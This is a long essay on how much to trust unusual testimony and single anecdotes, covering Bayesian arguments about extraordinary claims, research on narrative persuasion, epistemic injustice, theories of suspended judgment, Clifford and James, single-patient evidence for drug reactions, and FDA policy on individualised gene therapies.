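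People can feel certain of things that aren't true. *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (James, 1902) describes people who inhale diluted nitrous oxide and seem to discover one profound truth after another. The truth fades as they come round, and any words that remain prove to be "the veriest nonsense", but the sense of a profound meaning persists. James knew more than one person who believed the gas gave genuine revelations. He also quotes the writer J. A. Symonds, who felt God streaming into him like light under chloroform and woke up horrified to think that his brain's excitement had tricked him. Symonds later wondered whether the experience had been real after all.

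Drugs can therefore produce a feeling of certainty without any discovery. James did not dismiss all such states, and he kept some faith in what his own experiments with the gas had seemed to show him. But a listener who hears only "I have never been so sure of anything" learns little about whether the speaker is right.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the strange claim as evidence

In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson offered a different reason for taking strange reports seriously. He said that he would be very unlikely to make an extraordinary claim unless he had good reason to think it true. If other people are like him, then someone making such a claim is itself strong evidence that it is true.

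Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, answered Hanson in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Both men reasoned from Bayes' rule, but Hanson thought the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence applies mainly to subjects on which false claims are unusually common, while Yudkowsky thought it applies when a claim's prior probability is unusually low. Yudkowsky thought we reject claims of extrasensory perception so faint that only statistics can detect it more because their prior probability is low than because people tend to lie.

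Hanson's argument works very well when a stranger gives an exact fact that someone could check. Mark Xu points out that if a man introduces himself by that name, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows the same name. Perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu, so the introduction must have a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. The ratio can be this high even if some strangers lie. If one in 20 gave a false name, and each liar had a one in a million chance of choosing "Mark Xu", a false "Mark Xu" would turn up once in 20 million introductions. As in Price's lottery, there are so many possible wrong answers that a false answer is very unlikely to be this particular one.

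The name has to be one that liars do not favour. A commenter on Xu's post would be suspicious if the man said he was Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Suppose that one person in a million also has this name, but that one liar in 10,000 gives it as a joke. False introductions under it would then make up one in 200,000 of all introductions, five times as many as true ones, and the listener should put the probability that the man is telling the truth at about 17%.

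Suppose a man says that he woke in the night unable to move, saw figures around his bed and went aboard their ship. Many people have told this story, and another commenter in the Hanson exchange gives the obvious alternative, a hallucination during sleep paralysis. If we assume, very generously, that aliens abducted one person in a million, and that a thousand in a million had the hallucination and sincerely described it as an abduction, the chance that the man is right would be about 1 in 1,000. He is honest and had what he considers good reason to speak, but Hanson's argument fails here because, for every person who is right, a thousand who are wrong have the same reason.

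A claim can be too improbable to believe even if people rarely lie about such things. One commenter in the thread imagines someone claiming that a cup of coffee violated a conservation law. The commenter had never heard of anybody telling that lie, and thought people less likely to tell it than to lie about dead relatives, but the event's prior probability is so much lower that the claim still isn't credible. Yudkowsky's side has the stronger argument here. False reports can only be so rare, since some people are always joking, confused or ill, but there is no similar limit on how improbable an event can be.

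Hanson then built a mathematical version of his position in *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*. A forecaster gets an imperfect signal about the size of the next disaster, and benefits from both accuracy and the attention that a bigger forecast brings. The listener should mark the forecast down once for the attention-seeking, and again because big disasters are rarer than small ones. On Hanson's assumptions, neither correction depends on how improbable the forecast is, so a forecast of a disaster a thousand times worse should raise the listener's estimate a thousandfold. Hanson believed that attention-seeking is the larger problem in practice, but admitted that he had not shown it. The result also assumes that forecasters' errors follow a bell curve, which makes wild errors very rare, but these are the main worry with reports of ghosts or abductions.

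### How much stories move listeners

In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined 61 papers on whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the issue concerned health, a severe threat or themselves, while statistics were more persuasive when the stakes were low or fell on somebody else. Someone else's recovery will therefore be especially persuasive to a frightened patient deciding whether to try a remedy.

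Other reviews separate results by outcome. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics had a stronger influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had a stronger influence on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, also found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act.

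Stories also stay with people longer than statistics do. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% over a day, while that of a story faded by only 32%. If a trial result and a friend's account influence a listener equally at first, the friend's account will have about two and a half times as much influence a day later.

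None of this proves that listeners are making a mistake, since a story may deserve its influence. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. They asked 1,500 people online to estimate what percentage of analysts had rated an invented company positively, starting from 50. Each participant saw one analyst's verdict, which had an even chance of being about a different company. For two of the four companies, a short story came with the verdict. Participants made a first estimate, then learned whether the verdict was relevant. If it was not, they should have returned to 50.

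Given only the verdict, participants ended about 1 point from the right answer, but with the story they remained 4.2 points away and were more confident. The effect persisted when participants knew before reading the story that it was irrelevant, but disappeared when the story was neutral in tone. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

Four points out of a hundred is a small shift, and the companies were imaginary. Both conditions relied on a single analyst, so the experiment compares a vivid report with a plain one, not an anecdote with a large sample. The result is still a practical problem for Swinburne's advice to believe people until there is a reason for doubt. That advice works only if listeners can give up the belief afterwards, and these listeners could not fully do so even when paid to be accurate.

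### People who are believed too little

Listeners can also give a report too little weight. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A white woman falsely accuses Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape. His left arm is useless, which makes her account of the attack hard to believe, but the jury convicts him anyway.

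Fricker also describes people who cannot make themselves understood because their society has no words for what has happened to them. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's unwanted advances. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, and when she applied for unemployment benefit she could only give "personal reasons" for leaving, and her claim failed. An outsider might have taken her vague answer as a sign that she had no real reason, when she lacked a term for what had happened.

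Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied these ideas to medicine in 2014. They argued that ill people are especially vulnerable to unfair disbelief because others tend to assume that illness has made them confused or emotionally unstable. Many symptoms are also hard to describe, and patients may not express them in the form that doctors are trained to use. This is a philosophical argument illustrated with patients' own accounts, and it does not establish how often patients are unfairly disbelieved.

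Prejudice makes a listener overestimate the rate of false reports, and Bayes' rule can show the damage. Suppose a patient reports an unusual drug reaction that her doctor initially gives odds of 1 to 20, and that patients who have the reaction always report it. If 1 in 100 patients without the reaction would also report it, the likelihood ratio is 100 and the odds become 5 to 1 in favour. If the doctor wrongly assumes that 10 in 100 would, the ratio is 10 and the odds are 2 to 1 against. He has followed Hume's advice to weigh testimony against the improbability of the event, but he sends the patient home because he overestimated how often people like her make false reports.

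## The case for withholding belief

A doctor whose patient reports an unusual drug reaction can withhold belief without telling her that she is wrong. He then still has a reason to look out for a second case, which he would not have if he disbelieved her.

### A neutral opinion

Friedman asks whether a person withholds belief simply by thinking about a question without reaching an answer. She imagines a reader wondering whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The reader forgets the question when a plumber arrives to fix his shower. He believes neither answer, but he has only stopped thinking about the question. Another reader sees at once that she has no evidence about the jury and suspends judgment, which is a position on the question even though she believes neither answer.

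Withholding belief takes more than refusing to believe either answer. Friedman describes a man so afraid of spiders that he cannot bear to think about them, and therefore forms no belief about how well they see. He has no interest in the truth. Someone who changes the subject whenever a friend mentions the figure she saw by her bed is in much the same position, even if he says he is keeping an open mind.

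Friedman concludes that suspending judgment is an attitude of its own. An agnostic about God, for example, has a roughly neutral opinion on whether God exists. Withholding belief does not require a probability of 50%, because a person can favour one answer without having decided that it is true. A listener who thinks a story is more likely false than true may therefore still be withholding belief in it.

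### Whether withholding means inquiring

Someone with no evidence could go without a belief, so it is not obvious why she should also take a neutral attitude. In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) answers that people suspend judgment in order to inquire. She argues that a person is inquiring into a question if and only if they are suspending judgment on it.

Friedman begins with the oddity of saying "I know who won the election, but I wonder who won". People can be in this state, as when someone spends 20 minutes wondering where her keys are although she knows, and will soon remember, that she put them in her tennis bag. But Friedman thinks something has gone wrong in these cases, because an inquirer treats a question as open and knowing the answer closes it. Suspended judgment is the attitude that most obviously conflicts with knowing, so she infers that every inquirer suspends judgment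 about the question.

Friedman is more tentative in arguing that everyone who suspends judgment is inquiring. A man who wonders what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was should stop both inquiring into its colour and suspending judgment about it once he learns that Jefferson had no Ferrari. She explains this by treating suspension as a way of inquiring. This fits ordinary usage, since officials who don't mean to resume a match cancel it rather than suspend it.

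To inquire in this sense, a person need only want an answer, however weakly, and be alert to information that bears on it. A detective who has run out of leads is still inquiring if she remains curious about how the thief got out of the building. So is anyone who wonders how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512, without expecting ever to find out.

Some critics reject even this. Archer (2019), in *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*, argues that a person can reasonably think the evidence insufficient and not inquire, because she believes the question has no discoverable answer. In his later book, *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, he adds that people also inquire into things they already believe, in order to become certain. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, gives the example of a man who believes a film starts at eight but checks the programme anyway.

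McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, thinks philosophers have been using one name for several things. He calls a person agnostic if her confidence is too low for belief and too high for disbelief. To suspend judgment, on his account, is to put it off, intending to judge later or once some condition holds. Suppose a patient has had suspicious spots on her skin several times, and the tests have always come back negative. She has good reason to think the latest spots are harmless too, but a definitive result will arrive in a few days. The coming result gives her a reason to put off judgment, but no reason to be less confident in the meantime. Someone who has no idea whether Manchester United or Chelsea has the better goalkeeper, and no intention of returning to the question, is agnostic without putting off judgment.

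Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, makes the intention to judge part of the definition. On his tentative account, a person suspends judgment on a claim if she neither believes nor disbelieves it, believes that this is so, and intends to judge it one way or the other. He imagines a passenger, Ada, who says she is suspending judgment on whether her flight will be delayed. Five minutes before departure, she hears an official announcement that the plane needs an hour's repair, but she still says she is suspending judgment. She would be doing nothing wrong if suspending judgment only meant knowing that she had no belief. On Masny's account, she ought to respond to the announcement because she is supposed to be trying to reach a judgment. A drawback of this account is that nobody can sensibly suspend judgment on a question she considers unanswerable, which is the case Archer defends.

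McGrath's account best fits the reply "there is no evidence for that yet", because "yet" suggests that evidence may come and that the speaker will judge when it does. In Wagner's more exact description of such a commitment, a juror who has heard the first of four witnesses and feels inclined to convict commits to staying undecided until she has heard the other three.

If nobody is ever going to investigate, it is misleading to say that nobody can tell "yet". A light that a man saw in the sky for ten seconds in 1987 left nothing to examine, so his listener should say that nobody can tell now, which is agnosticism as Archer describes it. Masny's account is too demanding for someone who hears this story on a train and has no wish to settle it, and Friedman's may be too. But Ada is mistaken on any of these accounts, because she says she is waiting for evidence and then ignores it when it arrives.

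### Clifford against James

Whether a person may believe something on thin evidence is an old dispute. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe to carry emigrants, but talks himself out of his doubts because it has survived many storms. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, however sincere he was, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, and concludes that it is always wrong for anyone "to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

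Clifford did not think his rule ruled out trusting people. If an Arctic explorer reports how cold it was at a certain spot and how deep the sea was, anyone with no reason to doubt his honesty should believe him, since he could have measured both. An old whaler who says that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole should not be believed, because he had no means of finding out. The woman who took the herbal capsule could likewise report her own relief, but, like the whaler, she had no means of finding out whether her claim about its cause was true. Clifford's rule also forbids disbelief on thin evidence, since disbelieving a report means believing that it is false.

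William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that Clifford had considered only the aim of avoiding errors. People also want to believe truths, and someone who withholds belief whenever there is doubt will miss some of them. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound.

James allowed belief to go beyond the evidence only when the evidence could not settle the question and the choice was live, momentous and forced. By "live" he meant that both answers were real possibilities for the person choosing, and by "forced" that waiting would amount to choosing. He thought religious belief met these conditions but scientific questions seldom did. His example was X-rays, which had been discovered the year before. He noted that most people needed no theory of them and could go on weighing the reasons.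 Most people who hear a strange story can also wait before deciding whether to believe it.

Archer came to the dispute through his experience as a pastor in Trinidad and Tobago, where he lost his post, his church and many of his friends when his agnosticism about God became public. He now argues that practical considerations can be reasons to stay agnostic but never reasons to believe, which puts him closer to Clifford than to James.

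A simple scoring rule shows how the aims of gaining truth and avoiding error conflict. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, a false one loses k points, and withholding scores nothing. Believing a claim with probability p then scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). Disbelieving it scores above zero only if p is less than 1/(1 + k). Someone who counts an error as nine times as bad as a truth is good should therefore withhold belief on any claim with a probability between 10% and 90%. If she counts it as 99 times as bad, which is closer to Clifford's view, the range is 1% to 99%. Someone who weighs the two equally will hardly ever withhold. James thought that evidence could not settle which weights a person should use, because they express how she feels about being wrong.

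### What is left to withhold at 2%

People who assign a probability to every claim still have to decide what to call their attitude to a claim they consider 2% likely. Some of them think they have no belief to withhold, and if a critic objects to their number, they ask which number would be better.

One answer is that only 100% counts as belief and only 0% as disbelief, and everything in between is suspended judgment. This view has defenders. Del Rio (2022) does not hold it, but argues in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* that one of Friedman's objections to it fails. The view does make 2% neutral, but only because it treats nearly every probability as neutral. A man who is almost certain that his neighbour is not a werewolf would count as having suspended judgment about it. If disbelief is instead any sufficiently low probability, 2% looks like disbelief. The score above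 gives that result for anyone who counts an error as less than 49 times as bad as a truth is good.

The number also doesn't reflect how much the person knows. In Del Rio's example, Sophie has one ticket in a lottery with infinitely many tickets and a single winner, so she knows exactly why she should not expect to win. Philo has a ticket but doesn't know what it is for, how many others there are or whether any of them can win. Suspending judgment seems natural for Philo but strange for Sophie.

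Brössel and Eder, in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, discuss a similar case from del Rio. An urn contains only red and blue marbles, and the person drawing from it doesn't know how many there are of each. It seems reasonable for her to suspend judgment on whether the next marble will be blue, and also on whether the next ten all will be. But if she gives each draw an independent 50% chance of being blue, the chance of ten blue marbles is 1 in 1,024, and if low probabilities count as disbeliefs, she must disbelieve that all ten will be blue. Treating every mix of colours as equally likely raises the chance to 1 in 11, but it still falls towards zero as she considers longer runs of blue marbles, even though she has learned nothing about the urn.

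Brössel and Eder reply that a probability alone does not determine a person's attitude. They picture a reasoner who uses several methods of judging evidence and trusts them to different degrees, much as a layman trusts different experts. Her overall probability is the weighted average of the methods' figures. Suppose all of one listener's methods give about 2%, while another listener trusts two methods equally, and one gives 0.01% and the other 4%. Both listeners arrive at about 2% and might accept the same bets on the claim, but the one whose methods disagree has a much better reason to say that she does not know.

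*How should we ascribe the third stance?* offers a more practical test. It describes a person on the fence as someone who relies on neither the claim nor its denial when she reasons. Suppose a doctor gives a drug a 2% chance of having caused a rash, and leaves the rash out of the patient's notes on the grounds that the drug did not cause it. He is relying on the denial, so he disbelieves the patient. If he instead records the rash as a possible reaction and asks the next patient about it, he can be withholding belief while still giving the drug a 2% chance.

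Richard Dawkins drew a similar line on his scale of belief in God, which *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* discusses. He classed someone who thinks God very improbable, and lives as though God does not exist, as an atheist in practice. When a low probability rests on a good deal of evidence, the honest reply to a report is "I think that's very probably wrong", because "I'm keeping an open mind" hides an opinion that the other person could have argued with.

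### The burden on someone who denies

Truzzi thought that many self-described sceptics concealed opinions in this way. He helped found an American committee for investigating paranormal claims in 1976, but left soon afterwards because he thought it was more interested in debunking than in inquiry. In "On Pseudo-Skepticism" (1987) he agreed that whoever makes a claim has to prove it. A sceptic who says only that a claim is unproved has nothing to prove, because he has asserted nothing about the world. But a critic who says that the claim is false, or that an apparently telepathic result came from a flaw in the experiment, has made a claim of his own and needs evidence for it. A critic who blames a flaw has to show that it existed, not just that it was possible.

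This burden is sometimes easy to meet, because a critic can cite what everyone already knows. Someone can tell the woman with the capsule that her headache would quite possibly have gone anyway, because 49 in 100 people felt better on a dummy pill. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that her headache would have gone anyway, because nobody knows that about her particular headache.

### Telling withholding from dismissal

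A person can also suspend judgment for bad reasons. McGrath mentions a politician who does so on climate change to avoid feeling pressure to act against his donors' wishes. Five questions help distinguish reasonable withholding from dismissal phrased neutrally.

If nobody has investigated a claim, saying "there is no evidence" for it tells the listener almost nothing about whether it is true. William James complained in "The Will to Believe" that few scientists would even look at the evidence for telepathy. A leading biologist had told him that even if telepathy were real, scientists ought to suppress it.

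A trial with a few hundred patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, so its failure to find the reaction is only weak evidence against an anecdote. If a search would almost certainly have found the effect and did not, the listener has grounds for disbelief and should say so instead of claiming to be neutral.

One test of withheld belief is whether the person can say what would change their mind. Wagner's juror can, because she is waiting for three more witnesses. The condition must bear on whether the claim is true, which rules out McGrath's example of a person who puts off judgment until a cult leader gives permission. It must also be possible to meet, since better evidence is always conceivable and a listener could keep asking for it forever.

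**Is the experience accepted even where the explanation is not?** A listener who doubts the cause has no need to doubt the feeling.

Someone who rejects a patient's explanation because no controlled trial supports it should not replace it with another explanation that no trial supports.

A man tells his doctor that everything has tasted of metal since he started a new tablet. She says there's no evidence that the tablet does that, but she's keeping an open mind. He asks whether anyone has looked, and she supposes it would have come up in the trials, though she doesn't know how many people took part. When he asks what would convince her, she says it's just stress and suggests he stay on the tablet.

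The doctor accepts that the patient has the taste, but does badly on everything else. She doesn't know whether the trials asked about taste or were large enough to find the effect, and she doesn't say what would change her mind. She also suggests stress as the cause with less evidence than he has for the tablet, since he can at least point to the timing. She has told him that she doesn't disbelieve him, although she does. She may still be right that the tablet isn't the cause, because a new symptom can begin in the same week as a new tablet by coincidence.

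A woman tells her neighbour that a low hum keeps her awake, and that it comes from the new phone mast. "I believe you about the hum," he says. "I can't hear it, and I don't know about the mast." She asks whether he thinks it's all in her head. "It could be your ears, but I'd want a hearing test before I said so." Nobody has measured the sound in her bedroom. "If they switched the mast off on some nights without telling you which," he says, "and those were the nights you wrote down as quiet, I'd believe it was the mast. If you heard it just as often with the mast off, would you drop the idea?" She thinks she would.

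He accepts her report of what she hears and leaves the cause open. He has asked whether anyone has looked for an effect, and has proposed a search that would probably find one if it exists. He also wants evidence about her ears before he names them as the cause. He may privately give the mast no more than a 5% chance of being the cause, but he is still withholding belief because he has not ruled it out. His last question holds her to the standard he has accepted for himself, since she too has now said what would change her mind.

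## The case that one well-documented observation can be enough

The neighbour who doubted the phone mast was ready to change his mind after some nights of testing in one bedroom. He didn't ask for a trial with hundreds of people, because the claim was only about her. Some writers go further and hold that one case, if documented well enough, can settle a general question. The best-known version of this argument is in James's *1896 Society for Psychical Research President's Address*, written for a British society that investigated telepathy, mediums and ghosts. James argued that a single exception makes a universal statement false, so to overturn the rule that all crows are black, "it is enough if you prove one single crow ..."

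### What a white crow proves

James was right about the logic, but it applies only to claims that something always or never happens. One white crow refutes "no crow is white" but not "nearly all crows are black." Claims about causes work the same way. One kidney stone that a drug certainly caused disproves a doctor's claim that the drug never causes them, but it is no evidence against the claim that the drug is not the usual cause. A man whose cousin got a stone from the drug has learned only that the drug might have caused his own.

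The word "prove" also matters. A walker who sees a pale bird in a field at dusk may have seen a gull. If there is a 30% chance that it was a gull, there is a 30% chance that the sighting refutes nothing. In a reply that Chisholm (2010) quotes, the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell agreed that one white crow is enough, "but its skin should be deposited in a museum". With a skin, anyone can check the species and whether the feathers were bleached.

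James's white crow was a medium called Leonora Piper. He was convinced that in her trances she showed knowledge she had never gained through her eyes, ears or wits, though he did not know where it came from. He described the alternatives much as Hume would have. Either knowledge could reach a person without the senses, which would be a physical miracle, or Piper was deceiving people with a success unmatched in ordinary life, which would be a moral miracle. He chose the physical miracle but admitted that it is hard to say how far deceit can go, so a sceptic could still reject his conclusion.

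More ordinary explanations are also possible. Psi Encyclopedia's *Leonora Piper*, published by the same society, reports that James's mother-in-law and sister-in-law heard about Piper in 1885 from their maid, who was a friend of a servant in the Piper family. News about James's family could have reached Piper through the same two servants. Perhaps it didn't, and James relied on far more than that first sitting. But a reader today cannot check, and there is no museum specimen to examine.

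In the address, James warns about another medium, Eusapia Paladino. After sittings on an island, some members of the society had hastily drawn conclusions in her favour, and at that point she too would have passed for a white crow. James wrote that those conclusions "melted away" when they could watch her for longer and more cunningly in Cambridge.

James also had an argument that did not depend on Piper. Vague rumours about a businessman's credit weaken trust in him if they come from different quarters, even if none of them is proof. James thought reports of telepathy likewise weaken the presumption against it. Several independent travellers could persuade the Indian prince in the same way, but this reasoning fails if the reporters are all making the same mistake. A white crow is supposed to be enough on its own, without adding up reports.

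### Side effects that one patient can prove

Nobody can see that a drug caused an illness in the way they can see the colour of a crow. A patient who took a tablet and then fell ill might have fallen ill anyway, so his case can't usually overturn the claim that the tablet is harmless. Researchers verify only a minority of reports of drug reactions. Aronson and Hauben accept that most reports need checking, but argue that four kinds of harm are exceptions, because a doctor can establish the cause in the individual patient without relying on the timing of the illness.

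Some drug injuries consist of the drug itself. Triamterene, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water, can crystallize in urine. If a laboratory finds that a kidney stone consists wholly or mostly of triamterene, the usual rival explanations, such as diet or an inherited tendency, fail because neither could produce that stone in someone who had never taken the drug. The false report rate is then little more than the chance of a laboratory mix-up. A stone with only a trace of triamterene is much weaker evidence, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there, in which case Aronson and Hauben call it an innocent bystander.

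Sometimes the place or pattern of an injury shows its cause. Certain cancer drugs damage the surrounding tissue if they leak out of a vein during an infusion. An unrelated skin disease that began the same day would be unlikely to start around the needle. Even then, a doctor may not know exactly what did the harm. In Nicolau's syndrome, a rare condition, an injection into muscle cuts off the blood supply and skin dies, but researchers do not know how much the needle, the volume of fluid and the drug each contribute. The safe conclusion is that the injection as a whole caused the injury.

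A doctor can also reproduce some kinds of damage with a test. Certain drugs cause an allergic rash only where light reaches the skin, but a rash in June could also come from a plant or a new sun cream. In a photopatch test, the doctor puts the drug on two small areas of skin, puts the same preparation without the drug on two others, and shines ultraviolet light on one area of each pair. If only the area with both drug and light reacts, then neither the light, the drug nor the preparation was enough by itself. The test misses some real allergies, and in theory a mild irritant could cause a false positive by adding to light damage too slight to see.

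The last kind is infection from a product that contains live microbes or has become contaminated. Mumps vaccine can contain a live, weakened virus. A child who develops mumps after the vaccination may have caught an ordinary strain from a classmate, so the timing doesn't show that the vaccine was the cause. Geneticists can tell at least one vaccine strain from wild strains, so they can test a sample from the child to find out which caused the illness.

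None of these cases shows how common the harm is. Aronson and Hauben say measuring the risk would still take separate studies. Suppose doctors have published 20 cases of a stone made of some drug. If two million people took the drug, the reported rate is 1 in 100,000, and if 2,000 people took it, the rate is 1 in 100. The case reports do not include the number of users, or the number of stones that nobody sent to a laboratory. A patient choosing between two drugs needs those figures more than proof that the harm can happen.

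The list also covers only harms. A headache that goes away leaves no trace of the herb that supposedly removed it, so the woman who took the capsule needs another kind of evidence.

### Repeating the test in one patient

Doctors have long used rechallenge, giving a suspected cause again to see whether the effect returns. The man who tasted metal after starting a new tablet could stop taking it and see whether the taste went away, then start again and see whether it came back. If chance were the explanation, the taste would have to change by coincidence at every step. But he would know when he was taking the tablet, and someone who expects a taste of metal may notice one. Aronson and Hauben therefore give more weight to a rechallenge if the patient doesn't know it is happening, and also if the doctor compares the drug with a placebo.

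Fisher's tea test shows how such a trial could work. A pharmacist makes up eight weekly packs of identical capsules, four with the drug and four without, and puts them in random order. Neither the man nor his doctor knows the order. At the end he names the four weeks in which he tasted metal. If the drug has no effect on his sense of taste, he has a 1 in 70 chance of naming the right four. The test depends on the taste fading within a few days of stopping the drug, and on the capsule hiding any taste the drug itself has.

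This is a randomised trial with one participant. It answers his question better than a trial with thousands of people, which would estimate an average and might miss a reaction that only a few of them have, but it doesn't show how many others share his reaction. Doctors would not use this method to provoke a second life-threatening allergic reaction, and it doesn't work for permanent effects because they can't be repeated.

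The method also works badly when the effect is small and the symptom often goes away on its own. Suppose the herbal capsule helps the woman as much as paracetamol helped people in the trials, so that 59 in 100 of her headaches fade within two hours when she takes it and 49 in 100 when she takes a dummy. To have a four in five chance of a significant result at Fisher's 5% level, she would need about 390 headaches with the herb and 390 with the dummy. At one headache a week, that would take fifteen years. If her headaches hardly ever faded within two hours without treatment, a handful of successes with the herb would be persuasive.

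### Large effects against a steady background

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) base an argument on that difference. They begin with a child who came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the mother's kiss, in which someone closes the clear nostril while the mother blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out easily.

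Their calculation compares how fast the bead came out during the treatment with how fast it was coming out before. The kiss took less than ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. They count those periods as half a success rather than none, to avoid dividing by zero:

rate ratio = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

If the kiss had no effect and the bead was going to come out at a random moment in those two hours, the chance of it coming out during the kiss was 1 in 720.

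That figure is right only if someone would have told the story whether or not the kiss worked. If 720 families each spent ten seconds on a useless trick, on average one would see the bead come out during those ten seconds, and that family would be the one to report it. Glasziou and colleagues make the same objection to their own example, since people tend to notice and report successes. They therefore looked for a case series and found one in which the kiss worked for 15 of 19 children. They considered this enough to recommend the kiss without a randomised trial, but they would still want a trial to compare it with another method that works nearly as well.

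Glasziou and colleagues propose two conditions for trusting a treatment without a randomised trial. A difference as large as the one observed should have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, and the treatment should change the rate of the outcome by a factor of more than about ten. The second condition is meant to rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated people as the explanation. In simulations, such differences had to be implausibly large to produce rate ratios beyond five to ten. They call their proposal a rule of thumb and want more research to test it. They also point out that non-randomised studies badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the ratios were only about two.

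Laser treatment of a port-wine stain, a red birthmark, is an example of a slower effect. If a stain has not changed for ten years and fades within three months of the treatment, the ratio is 80. But the ten years contain only 40 periods of three months, so by the same reasoning as for the bead, the probability of a coincidence is about 1 in 41, or 2.4%. One patient therefore meets the condition on size but not the one on chance. Two patients would meet both, provided neither was picked out because the treatment had worked.

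The argument is strongest for conditions that stay the same or steadily get worse, such as a lodged bead or a cataract. Asthma, eczema, depression and headaches come and go, so a patient who tries a remedy on a bad day will often feel better soon afterwards whatever she takes. The ratio for paracetamol in treating headaches is only 1.2. A very large effect can still be clear even when a condition fluctuates. In an early series of operations for severe heartburn, the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% before surgery to 5% afterwards.

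### A treatment made for one baby

In 2025, American doctors gave a baby called KJ a gene-editing treatment designed for his own mutation. Mutter (2025) described it in *Personalisierte Gentherapie zur Rare Disease Behandlung* as the first use of personalised gene editing against a rare inherited disease. KJ's liver could not properly clear ammonia, which the body makes when it breaks down protein and which can damage the brain. According to OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026), he had become so ill that doctors put him on the liver transplant list, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the experimental treatment after a one-week review. After treatment, he could eat more protein while taking less medicine.

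Nobody could have run a randomised trial of a drug for one child. His case doesn't fit Glasziou's argument neatly either, because he was a growing baby on a special diet and several medicines, and his illness had good and bad spells. The case persuades largely because doctors had already identified the faulty gene and what the fault did, and had designed the treatment to correct it. The claim that the treatment would help therefore had a much higher prior probability than the claim that a herb cures headaches, so a less dramatic recovery could make it convincing. James, by contrast, had no explanation for what he thought he had seen with Piper.

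Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and his colleague Vinay Prasad built a policy on this reasoning. They proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025, and the agency published draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), the following February. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that the pathway covers treatments for groups of patients too small for a randomised trial. A developer has to identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and aim the treatment at it. AJMC (2026) adds that the developer must show that the treatment reached its target or made the intended edit. This evidence serves the same purpose as the museum skin, because a patient could improve for other reasons, but little besides the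 treatment could easily have corrected the gene.

Despite its name, the draft does not create a new route to approval. Developers must still meet the existing legal standards for safety and effectiveness, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*.

In October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, about what happens once a first version of a treatment works. Patients with the same disease often have different mutations, each of which needs a slightly different editor. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* describes how a developer could put several versions under one licence by defining in advance which parts may vary. The developer could then add a version for a new mutation based on results from earlier patients and laboratory tests, without a new clinical trial each time,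 but would have to test every version for unintended edits. MichBio, a trade association that broadly welcomes the plan, notes that the draft does not establish that laboratory findings predict how patients will do. Both drafts are non-binding, and comments on the October one were due by 27 November 2026.

Some critics support this approach for cases like KJ's but fear that it will be used too widely. In *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (Penn LDI, 2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe note that the February draft requires developers to justify why a randomised trial is infeasible. Yet Makary and Prasad had written that the pathway would also be available for common diseases, and another senior official said that the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. Lynch and Joffe worry that such broad use would inappropriately lower the FDA's standards. They also object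 that the agency first announced the policy in a journal article, against its own rules on issuing guidance.

Their worry about common diseases is serious. A common disease has enough patients for a trial, and its causes are usually less clear-cut than one faulty gene, so both reasons for accepting KJ's case become weaker. Others think the FDA still asks for too much. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* reports that a few commenters on its statistical advice for rare diseases wanted the FDA to reconsider its focus on randomised trials.

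Single cases can also mislead when nobody hears about the failures. McCarthy (2026) reported in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags in booming Chinese industry* that a young girl died in a Chinese gene-editing trial and her death went undisclosed. A medical university is now looking into it. Ten published recoveries could come from ten treated children or from fifty, so even a perfectly documented recovery may give a false idea of what the next patient can expect.

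## How often unusual reports turn out to be wrong

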